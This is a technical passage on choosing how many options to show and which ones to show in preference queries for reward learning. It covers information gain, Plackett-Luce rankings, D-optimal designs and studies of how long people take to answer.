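| Options | Gain at 90% accuracy (bits) | Accuracy that matches a pair at 90% | Accuracy that matches a pair at 75% |
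|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 1.02 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.37 | 66% | 49% |
| 6 | 1.88 | 54% | 38% |
| 8 | 2.25 | 48% | 32% |

A question with four options gives more information than a pair answered with 90% accuracy if the person picks the true best option more than about 66% of the time. With eight options, about 48% accuracy is enough to match the pair, because random guessing would be right only 12.5% of the time.

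These thresholds compare the information per answer, without accounting for how long each answer takes. If a question with four options takes twice as long as a pair, it has to yield more than the 1.06 bits from two pairs, which requires an accuracy of about 83%.

For a given accuracy, a question gives the least information when errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. If a 90% reliable person's mistakes among four options always landed on the option just to the right of the intended one (or on the leftmost, if the intended one was last), a balanced question would give 1.53 bits instead of 1.37, provided the system's model of the person's errors included this pattern.

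### When mistakes depend on how close the options are

A weakness of the noise-channel model is that its ideal question depends only on the directions of the differences between options, not their sizes. The designer can therefore shrink the differences as much as necessary to fit the options into the available range. The model would rate a choice between driving speeds of 50.0 and 50.1 km/h as highly as one between 40 and 60 km/h, although real people answer the first almost at random. Economists have modelled this difficulty in telling similar options apart since Luce's work in 1956, according to Benavoli and Azzimonti, whose tutorial includes one such model.

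Under the softmax rule of the Plackett-Luce model, accuracy depends on the gaps in reward and falls as the number of rivals grows. The next table compares three people who are all 90% accurate on a pair. The first stays 90% accurate with any number of options. The second gives the true answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks any option at random. The third follows the softmax rule, and their favourite leads each rival by 2.2 in reward. In every case, each option is equally likely to be the favourite.

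| Options | Always 90% accurate (bits) | Random one time in five (bits) | Softmax, lead of 2.2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2.25 | 1.84 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 3.14 | 2.57 | 0.60 |

In the last column, the gain peaks at 0.82 bits with five options and then falls. Each added option is another that the person might pick by mistake, so accuracy drops from 90% with two options to 75% with four and 38% with sixteen. A test that used only pairs could not distinguish the three people, so a designer has to measure accuracy on larger queries to know whether they are worth using.

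A full ranking helps the third person only a little. With four options, it gives 1.00 bits instead of 0.79, far below the maximum of 4.58. The three other options are tied, so their order is random, and the ranking adds information only when the favourite narrowly misses first place.

Adding an option can lower the gain if it resembles an existing one. Suppose a person prefers either A or B by 2.2, which means they pick the one they prefer 90% of the time, and the system considers both preferences equally likely. Asking about the pair gives 0.53 bits, but adding an exact copy of B lowers this to 0.50. The softmax rule keeps the odds between any two options the same whatever other options are shown, so the copy doubles the odds of a mistaken pick when A is better. A real person would probably notice the copy and treat the two as one option, keeping the gain at 0.53 bits.

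### Bits and correct predictions

Pallone and colleagues warn against using information gain to choose the number of options. Under their noise model, adding options always raises the gain, but they expect real answers to get noisier with more options. In the extreme case, they write, people face "decision paralysis" and their answers contain no useful information.

They tested pairs and triples on simulated readers choosing among 13,108 physics papers, with 100 runs per setting. At each step, the system considered 15 randomly drawn papers and chose the best pair or triple among them. Even with so few candidates, uncertainty about the reward function fell steadily, and it fell faster with triples. The researchers also measured how often the system wrongly predicted a reader's choice between two random papers. Triples led to fewer errors when answers had little noise and the system started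 with little information about the reader, but pairs led to fewer errors otherwise.

They report that under high noise the system learned nothing from triples. The theory doesn't explain this, because in the model a triple yields more bits than a pair at every noise level. Limiting the search to 15 papers may have contributed.

The theory does allow the two measures to disagree. Pallone and colleagues prove that a system which must predict the best of n options, after gaining I bits about the reward function, has an error rate of at least

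$$\frac{H - I - 1}{\log_2 n},$$

where H is the initial uncertainty about the answer to the test question. If all eight options in a test are equally likely and the system has gained 1 bit, it must be wrong at least a third of the time. Information is therefore necessary for good predictions, but the bound doesn't show that it is sufficient. For tests with two options, like the one in the simulation, the bound is never above zero and so places no limit on the error.

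### Learning a ranking from winners

In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) reached a result that seems to contradict the log₂ K ceiling. They asked how many rounds a system needs to rank n items when it shows K of them per round and a Plackett-Luce person picks a winner. The ranking may be wrong only about items whose scores (e raised to the reward, scaled so that the top score is 1) are within ε of each other. It must meet this standard with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of rounds grows as

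$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta},$$

and K does not appear. Showing 20 items at a time takes as many rounds as showing two, up to a constant factor.

One of their algorithms shows why. It works in four steps.

1. Find an item close to the best. Keep a current champion, show it many times with K − 1 challengers, replace it if one of them clearly does better, and continue until every item has had a turn.
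2. Divide the other items into groups of K − 1 and add the champion to each group.
3. Show each group many times, and estimate how often each item would beat the champion from the rounds that one of the two wins.
4. Sort the items by these estimates.

Larger sets mean fewer groups, about n/K of them. But when the items in a group have similar scores, each wins only about one round in K, so each group needs K times as many rounds, which cancels the benefit of having fewer groups.

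Saha and Gopalan prove that no method that treats the items' labels as interchangeable can do better than this algorithm in the worst case, so the cancellation isn't a flaw of the algorithm. Their hard cases contain good items, bad items and one item in between, and each level beats the next with probability ½ + ε. In these cases, one round gives at most a constant times ε² of evidence about which items are good, whatever the value of K.

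The result changes if the person ranks their top m items. Each item now appears in about m rounds out of K, and the required number of rounds falls by a factor of m:

$$\frac{n}{m\,\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta}.$$

This is also the best possible rate for such methods. In simulations with 20 and 50 items, averaged over 50 runs, longer top-m lists gave more accurate rankings after the same number of rounds.

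### Reconciling the worst case with the ceiling

Saha and Gopalan suggest that a winner among K items carries on the order of ln K bits, which they say is not much more than a pair does. That can't be the whole explanation, since a winner among 45 items could carry 5.5 bits. The bound from their hard cases gives a better explanation. The ceiling of log₂ K bits assumes that the reward function determines the answer, but in the hard cases the items are so close that the answer is mostly noise.

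A short calculation shows what happens in between. Suppose the rewards of K options are independent under the belief, each with a small variance σ². The softmax probability of each option then differs from 1/K in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the average of the set. The information gain depends on the square of that difference, and comes to about

$$IG \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2\ln 2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

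The bracket is ½ for a pair and never exceeds 1, so when options are nearly equal, picking the best of any number of them gives less information than two pairwise comparisons. In Saha and Gopalan's result, this factor of two is absorbed into the constant.

A Plackett-Luce ranking is a series of picks, each choosing the best of the remaining options. When the options are nearly equal, earlier picks barely change the belief, so the information gains from the picks add up. The table shows how many pairwise comparisons between independent options of the same kind an answer about nearly equal options is worth.

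| Options | Best pick | Full ranking | Pairs contained in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 7.1 | 15 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 10.6 | 28 |

The same sum reproduces the m-fold saving from asking for a ranked top m instead of only a winner. With 20 nearly equal options, picking a winner gives as much information as 1.9 pairwise comparisons, and ranking the top five gives as much as 9.4, or about five times as much as picking a winner.

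For best picks, extra options help most when the differences between them are large compared with the noise in the person's answers. This is more likely early in learning, when the system has yet to learn the clear distinctions. Later, the open questions are mostly about near-ties, and a best pick among eight gives little more information than a best pick among four. A ranking of eight keeps most of its advantage, as long as people judge the lower places as carefully as the first.

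### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

A ranking of six options settles 15 pairs but carries at most 9.49 bits, because the order of some pairs follows from the order of others. Fifteen independent error-free answers could carry 15 bits. If the person makes no errors, ten comparisons, each chosen after the previous answer, are always enough to put six options in order.

Mistakes in a ranking also depend on each other. If a person misreads the best of six options and puts it last, that one mistake reverses five pairs.

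OpenAI ran into this problem with InstructGPT, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. To collect comparisons faster, the researchers had about 40 contractors rank four to nine replies to each prompt (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs but at most 18.5 bits of information. At first, the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass because it trained on the same reply in as many as eight pairs. They then kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example. This stopped the overfitting, improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, and let the model process each reply once instead of once per pair.

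Their training loss still splits each ranking into pairs and averages over them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared this with fitting the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. They assumed that the reward is linear in fixed features and that people rank according to the Plackett-Luce model. Both methods converge on the true weights, because any pair taken from a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model. With a lot of data, fitting whole rankings gives estimates that vary less around those weights.

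Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for limited data seem to favour splitting rankings into pairs, because their bound on the squared error has a factor of K⁴ for whole rankings but not for pairs. They think this factor comes from a loose proof, not from a real disadvantage of using whole rankings.

Splitting rankings into pairs appears to be only slightly less efficient than using them whole. If all the options have nearly equal rewards, the variance formulas imply that splitting wastes about 6% of the data for rankings of four options and 12% for rankings of nine. A project that already trains on split pairs would gain little accuracy by switching to whole rankings.

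Splitting a ranking into pairs does more damage when the system keeps a belief and uses it to choose the next question. A ranking of six holds about 7 comparisons' worth of information, but an update that treats its 15 pairs as independent counts 15. The belief becomes too narrow, and the system stops asking about things it hasn't really learned. The Plackett-Luce update avoids this and takes little computation, since a ranking of six requires only five softmax probabilities.

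If the software accepts only pairs, the system can give each pair a lower weight. For options with nearly equal rewards, a weight of 3/(K + 1) per pair makes the width of the belief match the actual error of the estimate. A ranking of four options has 6 pairs with weight 0.6 each, and a ranking of nine has 36 pairs with weight 0.3 each, so the longer ranking counts three times as much in total. InstructGPT's loss averages over the pairs, which gives both rankings the same total weight and so underweights the longer ones.

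## Building a query with several options

After choosing K, a designer has to decide which K options to show. A collection of n items gives N = "n choose K" possible option sets. With 1,000 robot movements and six per query, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ sets, and a person could rank each set in 720 ways. The program therefore needs a quick way to score one set and a way to search without scoring every set.

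### Estimating the information in a ranking

The exact estimate of information gain adds up a term for every possible answer. Myers and colleagues replace that sum with random draws:

1. Draw M reward functions w₁, …, w_M from the belief.
2. For each w_m, simulate a person with that reward function and draw one ranking x_m of the K options from the Plackett-Luce model.
3. Compute the probability of x_m under w_m, the reward function that produced it.
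4. Compute the average probability of x_m under all M reward functions.
5. Divide the first probability by the second, take the logarithm, and average the result over the M draws.

$$IG(Q) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log_2\frac{P(x_m \mid Q, w_m)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m'=1}^{M}P(x_m \mid Q, w_{m'})}.$$

A query scores well if each simulated person's ranking is much more likely under their own reward function than under the others.

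Suppose two equally likely reward functions remain. The first gives options A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the second gives them 0, 1 and 2. A simulated person with the first reward function produces the ranking A, B, C with probability 0.486. Under the second, that ranking has probability 0.024, so the average is 0.255. The ratio of 0.486 to this average is 1.91, so the draw contributes 0.93 bits. Occasionally the same person ranks them C, B, A by mistake, which contributes −3.40 bits. Averaged over all six rankings, the gain is 0.52 bits.

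With 100 draws, the standard error in this example is about 0.09 bits. A search that compares hundreds of sets tends to pick one whose score is too high by chance, so rescoring the best few with fresh draws is worthwhile.

The random draws save time only for longer rankings. With 100 samples, the estimate takes 10,000 ranking probabilities whatever the number of options. The exact sum takes 2,400 for rankings of four, 72,000 for six and about 4 million for eight. In general, drawing takes less computation when K! exceeds M, so a designer who uses rankings of four is better off listing all 24 answers.

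The ceiling of log₂ M bits applies here too, so 100 samples can't register all the information in an error-free ranking of six.

### Searching the option sets

Myers and colleagues search by simulated annealing. Each run starts from a set of six movements and repeatedly proposes swapping one movement for another. They make 10 runs of 30 steps each and keep the best set found, so the program scores only about 300 sets. With their settings, the search is sensitive by the end of a run to differences of less than 0.01 bits, far below the noise in the score. More draws per set would probably help more than extra steps.

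A simpler method is to score a random subsample of sets and take the best. With 459 random sets, there is a 99% chance that at least one belongs to the top 1%, however large the pool is. But the top 1% of 10¹⁵ sets is still 10¹³ sets, and the best of them may be much better than a typical one.

The third method adds options one at a time. The program finds the best pair, then adds whichever third option gives the highest score, and continues until the set has K options. Building a set of six from 1,000 movements takes about 503,000 evaluations, nearly all of them for the first pair. Starting from the best of a few thousand random pairs cuts this to several thousand.

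For full rankings, adding an option never lowers the true gain under the Plackett-Luce model, because a ranking of five options contains a ranking of any four of them. For best picks, adding an option can lower the gain, as the example with a copied option showed, so the program should be allowed to stop before it reaches K. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection doesn't apply to adding options within a query, even for rankings, because it requires diminishing returns. A single option gives no information until a second is added, so the second can add more than the first.

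### Why mixed populations can require rankings

Besides carrying more bits, rankings can distinguish some populations that anonymous pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half the people answering have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the other half have 0, 1 and 2, and the system doesn't know who gave which answer. The answers on every pair split 50–50. People who don't care about any of the options would produce the same splits, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish the two populations.

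Rankings can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. B comes first 24% of the time in the divided population and 33% of the time in the indifferent one. The order A, B, C appears 26% of the time in the divided population and 17% in the indifferent one. The rankings differ because each one shows how one person's judgments go together, which is information that separate anonymous comparisons lose.

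Several pairwise comparisons can replace a question with several options if the system knows that one person made them all with the same preferences in mind. But grouping answers by person isn't always enough. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry.

They model such populations as a mixture of g reward functions, each with an unknown share of the answers. Building on a theorem by Zhao and colleagues, they show that rankings of K options are generally enough to recover all the reward functions and shares, given unlimited data, if

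$$g \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !\,.$$

The brackets round down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. The guarantee covers only one reward function when rankings have four or five items, two when they have six, six when they have eight, and 24 when they have ten.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one simulation, Myers and colleagues used rankings of six items with five hidden reward functions, well outside the bound, and information gain still chose much better queries than the other methods. Each reward function in that simulation was linear in only three features, which restricts the possible mixtures far more than the theorem assumes.

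Their method also needs to know g in advance. They suggest fitting several values of g and comparing the results.

### Experiments with rankings of six

The main experiments used two hidden reward functions and two collections of movements: 1,000 flights of a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 351 recordings of a Fetch robot arm putting a banana on one of three shelves. The belief covered the weight vectors and the shares. A single sampling run tends to stay near one explanation of the data, so the experiments used 100 separate runs and kept only the last sample from each.

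The first experiment tested whether modelling the mixture mattered. With 100 simulated pairs of people and 15 random queries, the error of the two-reward model fell as answers came in, while a model with one reward function showed no improvement.

They then used 75 simulated pairs of people to compare selecting queries by information gain, by volume removal and at random. The main measure was how well the system predicted answers to random queries. On Lunar Lander, information gain needed about 35% less data than random selection and about 60% less than volume removal, which did worse than random. On the Fetch robot, it needed about 25% less data than either. By a second measure, the error in the learned weights, information gain was significantly better on Lunar Lander but not on Fetch.

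Information-gain queries also led to better behaviour. A spacecraft controller was trained on each of the 150 learned reward functions, and the controllers based on information-gain queries scored significantly better on the true rewards than those based on random queries (p < 0.05).

Two online studies tested the method with people. In the first, 24 participants ranked spacecraft flights. Each query came with an instruction to prefer either soft landings or staying in the air as long as possible, and this instruction was hidden from the system. In the second, 26 people worked in 13 pairs on the banana task. The middle shelf was meant for fruit but was full, the top shelf held cooked meals, and the bottom shelf held toys, so people could reasonably disagree. For each query, the experimenters picked one member of the pair to answer.

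Each participant or pair ranked 15 sets chosen by information gain and 15 random sets, in mixed order, followed by 10 random sets for testing. On Lunar Lander, nine or ten sets chosen by information gain did as well as 15 random ones, or about 35% fewer. On the Fetch robot, the reduction was about 10% by the end, with a larger lead early on. Learning was significantly faster with information gain in both studies (p < 0.05).

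The studies show that choosing the option sets helps when people give rankings. They don't show how rankings compare with pairs, because everyone always ranked six options. The disagreement in the first study was also artificial, since it came from the instructions.

### D-optimal designs for fixed lists

Projects that collect thousands of rankings can't search for each query separately. D-optimal design, which works for large batches of pairs, extends to rankings by counting every pair in each ranking.

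Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, consider a project whose option sets already exist, such as a list of questions with K answers each. The designer decides only how often to ask about each list. Write π(i) for the share of queries that go to list i, and ψ_jk for the difference vector between options j and k. Their method, Dope, chooses the shares that maximise

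$$\log\det V_\pi, \qquad V_\pi = \sum_i \pi(i)\sum_{j<k \,\in\, \text{list } i}\psi_{jk}\psi_{jk}^{\top}.$$

This is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. The program then draws lists at random according to π, collects the rankings, and fits a Plackett-Luce model to them. The shares don't depend on any answers, so the project can plan all its queries in advance.

They prove that these shares also minimise the largest uncertainty among the lists, where a list's uncertainty is the sum of ψᵀV_π⁻¹ψ over its pairs. This maximum is then equal to d, the number of features. An optimal plan needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists, so a project with 10 features needs at most 55, even if it has a million to choose from.

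Drawing lists uniformly does not provide this protection. If only one list in 1,000 tests a certain feature, a uniform draw selects such a list 0.1% of the time. An optimal design selects one much more often.

After t rankings, the largest squared prediction error for any list is at most on the order of K⁶d²/t, ignoring logarithmic factors. The K⁶ factor builds on Zhu and colleagues' K⁴ bound, which may be loose, so it isn't a reason to avoid longer rankings.

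In their tests, simulated people answered according to a Plackett-Luce model, and each result averages 100 runs:

| Data | Lists | Options per list | Rankings needed by Dope | Rankings needed by the best rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 | 4 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar (chatbot answers) | 2,000 | 5 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic (chatbot answers) | 2,000 | 2 | 300 | 1,000 |

For the last two rows, they fitted the simulated reward function to the answers in the dataset. The model that generated the answers was therefore always the one the method assumed.

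The formula for V_π leaves out how predictable each pair's order is. This makes no difference if all the rewards are nearly equal, because the exact information matrix for rankings of K options is then a constant multiple of the one used here. But if some options are obviously better than others, the design overvalues comparisons with predictable outcomes. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a version that adapts to the estimated rewards and found no benefit for pairs, but the correction may matter more for long lists that mix good and bad answers.

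### D-optimal designs for subsets

If the designer can put any K items together, the same objective applies to every possible subset. With 100 answers and rankings of ten, there are 17 trillion subsets, too many even to store their shares. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, solve this with a randomised version of the Frank-Wolfe method, which builds up the distribution π by adding one subset at a time:

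1. Start from a simple distribution over a few subsets and compute V_π.
2. For every pair of items, compute the uncertainty ψᵀV_π⁻¹ψ and store it.
3. Draw a random sample of subsets and score each one by adding up the stored uncertainties of its pairs.
4. Move some probability from the current distribution to the subset with the highest score. A line search finds the amount that raises the determinant most.
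5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then draw the queries from the final distribution.

Step 2 makes the method fast. One hundred items form only 4,950 pairs, and scoring a subset of ten then means adding up 45 stored numbers, one for each pair in it.

In theory, sampling can slow convergence in proportion to the number of subsets divided by the sample size. For 17 trillion subsets and samples of 100,000, that is a factor of about 170 million. But the proof assumes that a step makes no progress unless the sample contains the best subset, and a good subset is usually almost as useful. In tests with subsets of three from 100 answers, about 100 steps were typically enough and took under three minutes on a large server.

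Thekumparampil and colleagues tested the method on search results and chatbot answers. With simulated responses to queries of two or three options, it ranked items more accurately than random subsets and two clustering methods did. They then tested a range of larger subsets, taking the responses from stored relevance rankings of 100 answers. The method beat random subsets at every size, and both improved as the subsets grew. These responses contained no random mistakes, so larger subsets probably helped more than they would with people.

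The scoring in step 3 can favor queries that contain near-copies. Suppose a query has four options that differ in one feature, which runs from 0 to 1. Placing two options at each end gives a total squared difference of 4, compared with 2.22 for even spacing, so the method selects two pairs of near-copies. That is the right choice if answers are so noisy that only the largest differences can be detected. If people answer reliably, ranking near-copies against each other wastes their effort. Rescoring the selected subsets with the ranking estimator would reveal this problem.

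### Queries made of good recommendations

Information gain and D-optimal design both favor questions that help the system learn the whole reward function. Often the system only has to find one option the person likes, and some of that knowledge doesn't help it do so.

Suppose a passenger can choose between two careful driving styles, A and B, and two reckless ones, C and D. There is a 70% chance that A is worth 10 and B is worth 8, and a 30% chance that it's the other way round. One of C and D is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The passenger always chooses the most valuable style offered.

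| Query | Information gain (bits) | Expected reward of the better option |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.881 | 10 |
| C or D | 1 | 3 |
| A or C | 0 | 9.4 |

Maximizing information gain selects the question of which reckless style is less bad. The answer can't change the recommendation, which is A with an expected reward of 9.4. Asking about A and B instead raises the expected reward of the final recommendation to 10.

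The last column is a good way to score queries. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that if people choose without errors, the best set of K options to recommend is also the best set to ask about. A set's value as a recommendation is the expected reward of the option the person picks from it. Its value as a query is the expected reward of the single option the system would recommend after seeing the pick.

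*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives the full argument, which has two steps. First, a set's value as a query is at least its value as a recommendation, because the system can always recommend the option the person picks, or something better. Second, any query can be changed by replacing each option with the item the system would recommend if the person picked that option. The person can choose freely among these items, so the new set's value as a recommendation is at least the old set's value as a query. Therefore, no query can be worth more than the best recommendation set.

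For each plausible reward function, a good set includes an option that scores well under it. The K options with the highest expected rewards are often similar to each other, and showing them is the best policy only if people pick at random.

The result also makes the search easier. With error-free choices, the expected reward of the best option has diminishing returns as the set grows, so the program can add options one at a time with the 63% guarantee (if no reward is negative). The replacement step in the proof gives an even faster method, query iteration, which repeats the replacement until the set stops changing. It can stop at a poor set, so the starting point matters. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report these computing times:

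| Method | 187 items | 506 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search by value as a query | 1,815 seconds | 2 weeks |
| Exact search by value as a recommendation | 405 seconds | 2 days |
| Adding one option at a time | 1.02 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Query iteration | 0.15 seconds | 0.05 seconds |

Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, apply the idea to searches over continuous designs. Their score is the expected reward of the best option in the query,

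$$\text{qEUBO}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{x \in Q} R(x)\Big].$$

The score ignores mistakes, but this makes little difference under the softmax model. People often pick the worse option only when the rewards are close, and then the mistake hardly matters. With β = 1, the expected loss from a pair is largest at a reward gap of 1.28, where people err 22% of the time and lose 0.28 on average. Astudillo and colleagues prove that a query chosen by their score leads to a recommendation within 0.28 of the best that any pair could achieve if people answered without mistakes. The margin grows to 0.60 for four options and 0.81 for six.

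The tests of the score covered six problems with four to seven dimensions, three of them based on real data, such as people's preferences for sushi and for animations of fire. Simulated people who made mistakes answered the queries, and each method chose 150 queries after an initial random set. The new score found better designs than every rival on five of the six problems when queries had two options, and on all six when they had four. Going from two options to four reduced the number of queries needed, but going up to six gave a smaller and less consistent improvement.

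One competing method chose queries by how much information they would give about which design is best, which avoids the waste in the driving example. It did worse and took longer to compute, 13 to 25 seconds per query compared with 7 to 12, because it relies on a difficult approximation. The tests didn't include choosing queries by information gain about the whole reward function.

The choice of score therefore depends on how the answers will be used. For picking one item from a known collection, the expected reward of the best option is a simple and effective score. A reward function for training a robot or a language model has to work for options that nobody has seen yet, including bad ones, so asking someone to compare C and D may be worthwhile.

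### Batches of queries with several options

A program can choose b such queries at once by treating each option set as one item, with K possible answers if the person picks one option or K! if they rank them all, and applying the same joint score as for pairs. There are usually too many combinations of rankings to list, but the program can still estimate the score by sampling. It draws a reward function and simulates how a person with that reward function would rank the options in every query in the batch. It then compares the joint probability of those rankings under that reward function with their average joint probability under all M sampled reward functions.

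The program keeps a table with M rows and M columns. The entry in row m, column m′ is the probability of the m-th simulated person's answers so far under reward function m′. To evaluate a candidate query, the program simulates one ranking per row, computes that ranking's probability under every reward function, and multiplies the matching table entries by these probabilities. Each candidate requires M² ranking probabilities, regardless of how many queries are already in the batch.

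The pool is too large to score in full at every step, so the program either searches it by annealing or scores only a random subsample. If every step uses the same subsample and the scores are accurate, the 63% guarantee holds relative to the best batch in that subsample.

Rankings also reach the log₂ M ceiling sooner than pairs. Two error-free rankings of six could carry 19 bits, but an estimate from even 1,000 samples can't exceed about 10, and evaluating each candidate then requires computing a million ranking probabilities. For large batches, it's more practical to add up the matrices ψψᵀ from all the queries and maximise the determinant of the sum.

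With a mixed population, the joint score depends on whether the same person answers every query. If a different person answers each query, the program should draw one of the hidden reward functions afresh each time. If one person answers the whole batch with the same preferences in mind, the program should draw a single reward function and use it throughout. The probabilities in the table have to be calculated the same way, or the score will leave out the information that the answers together give about which group the person belongs to.

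## How many options people can judge well

Picking the best of eight options can give four times as much information as a pairwise choice, but the person has to read four times as many options. To compare question sizes fairly, a designer needs to measure bits per unit of effort, and the simplest unit is reading one option. For someone who is right 90% of the time at every size and whose errors are spread evenly over the other options, the noise-channel formula gives 0.27 bits per option read for a pair, 0.34 for three or four options, and 0.28 for eight. If reading is the only effort, the best size is three or four, and eight options are hardly better than two.

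### Fixed costs and falling accuracy

Each question also has a cost that doesn't depend on K, such as reading the instructions or clicking an answer. If this takes as long as reading F options, the quantity to maximise is

$$\frac{IG(K)}{F + K}.$$

The best size also depends on how accuracy falls as options are added. The table shows the best size for each of the three people compared earlier, who are all 90% accurate on pairs but differ in accuracy on questions with more options.

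| Fixed cost F, in options read | Best K, always 90% accurate | Best K, random one time in five | Best K, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 |

A fixed overhead favours questions with more options, but only slightly if accuracy falls as fast as the softmax rule predicts. Four options give at least 85% of the best possible rate in every cell except the top right one, where they give 75%, so four is a reasonable default for a designer who knows neither F nor the pattern of errors.

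F is small for robot movements. If each clip lasts 10 seconds and answering takes 4 seconds, F is 0.4, and the best size is four for the person who is always 90% accurate and two for the softmax person. Chatbot replies also take a long time to read (a 300-word reply takes 75 seconds at 240 words a minute), but the prompt only has to be read once. A prompt as long as one reply raises F by 1, so showing several replies to the same prompt becomes more worthwhile.

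### How long larger questions take

Market researchers have timed how long people take to choose among different numbers of options. *The Number of Choice Alternatives in Discrete Choice Modeling* (Pinnell and Englert, 1997) reports three surveys in which people chose between described products. They could also answer "none" to any question.

| Respondents | Median time for a pair | Median time for a larger question |
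|---|---|---|
| About 300 health benefits managers | 17 seconds | 24 seconds (four options) |
| 250 consumers | 9 seconds | 12 seconds (four options) |
| Part of a group of 260, first 12 questions | 9.4 seconds on average | 15.6 seconds on average (seven options) |

Fitting a straight line through each pair of times gives a fixed time per question equal to the time needed to read about three, four and six options, respectively. At these speeds, a question with four options beats a question with two options answered with 90% accuracy if the person finds the true best option at least 72% to 74% of the time. With seven options, 62% is enough. A person whose choices follow the softmax model would find the best option 75% of the time with four options and 60% with seven, so they should see four options rather than seven.

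The short times may partly reflect skimming. In the third survey, some people answered 12 questions about pairs before switching to sets of seven. By the end, they needed only about 7 seconds per question, barely more than other people needed for a pair. Each product had seven features, so a set of seven contained 49 facts, too many to read in 7 seconds.

But skimming didn't obviously make the answers worse. In a surprise test, people who had chosen from seven products correctly recalled 35% of their chosen product's features, compared with 24% for people who had chosen from pairs. Preferences estimated from sets of seven also predicted 66% of other people's pairwise choices, while those estimated from pairs predicted 63%. Both estimates used 12 questions per person, but people could have answered about 20 pairs in the time that 12 sets of seven took, which might have closed the gap.

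### Ranking food images

The largest experiment on set size used rankings. In *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019) asked more than 7,000 crowd workers to rank images of food by their similarity to a reference image, in order to place 3,000 images on a map where similar foods lie close together. The workers answered 192,000 questions, ranking either two or four images in each. The paper counts the reference image too, so it calls these sets of three and five. The system chose the sets either at random or by information gain, and the researchers ran each combination of set size and selection method three times.

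They tested the maps on 1,200 held-out comparisons. For the same total labelling time, ranking four images at a time gave more accurate maps than ranking two, and choosing the sets by information gain improved accuracy further. The learning method used only the comparisons between neighbours in each ranking, three of the six pairs among four images, so the results may understate the value of larger sets.

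A simulation with 500 items helps explain the result. When each comparison between neighbours was counted as one unit, larger sets chosen by information gain did better than smaller ones, even when a third of the simulated answers were wrong. Random sets did about equally well at every size, so the advantage per comparison depended on how the larger sets were chosen as well as on their size.

In a separate timing study, workers ranked random sets of two to nine images. The time they took rose modestly up to six images and much more steeply after that. If ranking six nearly equal options gives about as much information as seven pairwise comparisons, as the Plackett-Luce model implies, the modest extra time is well worth it.

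Canal and colleagues also found that workers answered larger sets more coherently. For each set size, they learned a map from all the answers (over 80,000) and measured how well each answer agreed with it. Agreement was significantly higher for rankings of four (p = 0.007). They suggest that extra images give people context. Two images can resemble the reference in different ways, and a third may make it clearer which kind of similarity matters.

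The way the researchers removed unreliable workers could also explain the larger sets' higher coherence. Each batch of 25 questions contained one repeat, and the researchers discarded the batch if the two answers differed. Someone clicking at random gives the same order twice half the time with two images, but only one time in 24 with four. The filter therefore removed far more careless answers from the larger sets, which could raise their coherence even if the extra images didn't help anyone. It may have helped the larger sets in the accuracy test too. The map for the larger sets also drew on three times as many comparisons, so it was probably more accurate, which would raise agreement.

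The timings may not carry over to other material. People can take in six photographs at a glance, but they have to watch robot clips one after another. Judging similarity to a reference is also a different task from stating a preference.

### Does error grow with the number of options?

Economists have measured how much noisier answers to choice surveys get as questions become more complex. *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates* (Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues, 2005) varied five aspects of a travel survey: the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels, and the number of questions. All five affected how consistently people chose. *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context* (Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller, 2015) varied the same five aspects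 and also found that each affected consistency, and that people were more likely to abandon the survey when questions had five options.

*Effects of stated choice design dimensions on model estimates*, a British follow-up, suggests that complexity may matter less than expected. *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?* (Chung, Boyer and Han, 2011) found that the best design had five options per question and six questions per survey, so more options don't always make answers less consistent.

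For preference learning, it matters whether complexity changes only the noise or also the preferences people express. Caussade and colleagues found no systematic effect on willingness to pay, which is the ratio of one attribute's weight to the weight on price. Meyerhoff and colleagues found that correcting for the extra noise didn't significantly change willingness to pay. If these results hold generally, K affects the rationality coefficient β but not the direction of the weight vector, and a system can combine answers from questions of different sizes by giving each size its own β. But Chung and colleagues did find changes in willingness to pay, so a designer should test this assumption before relying on it.

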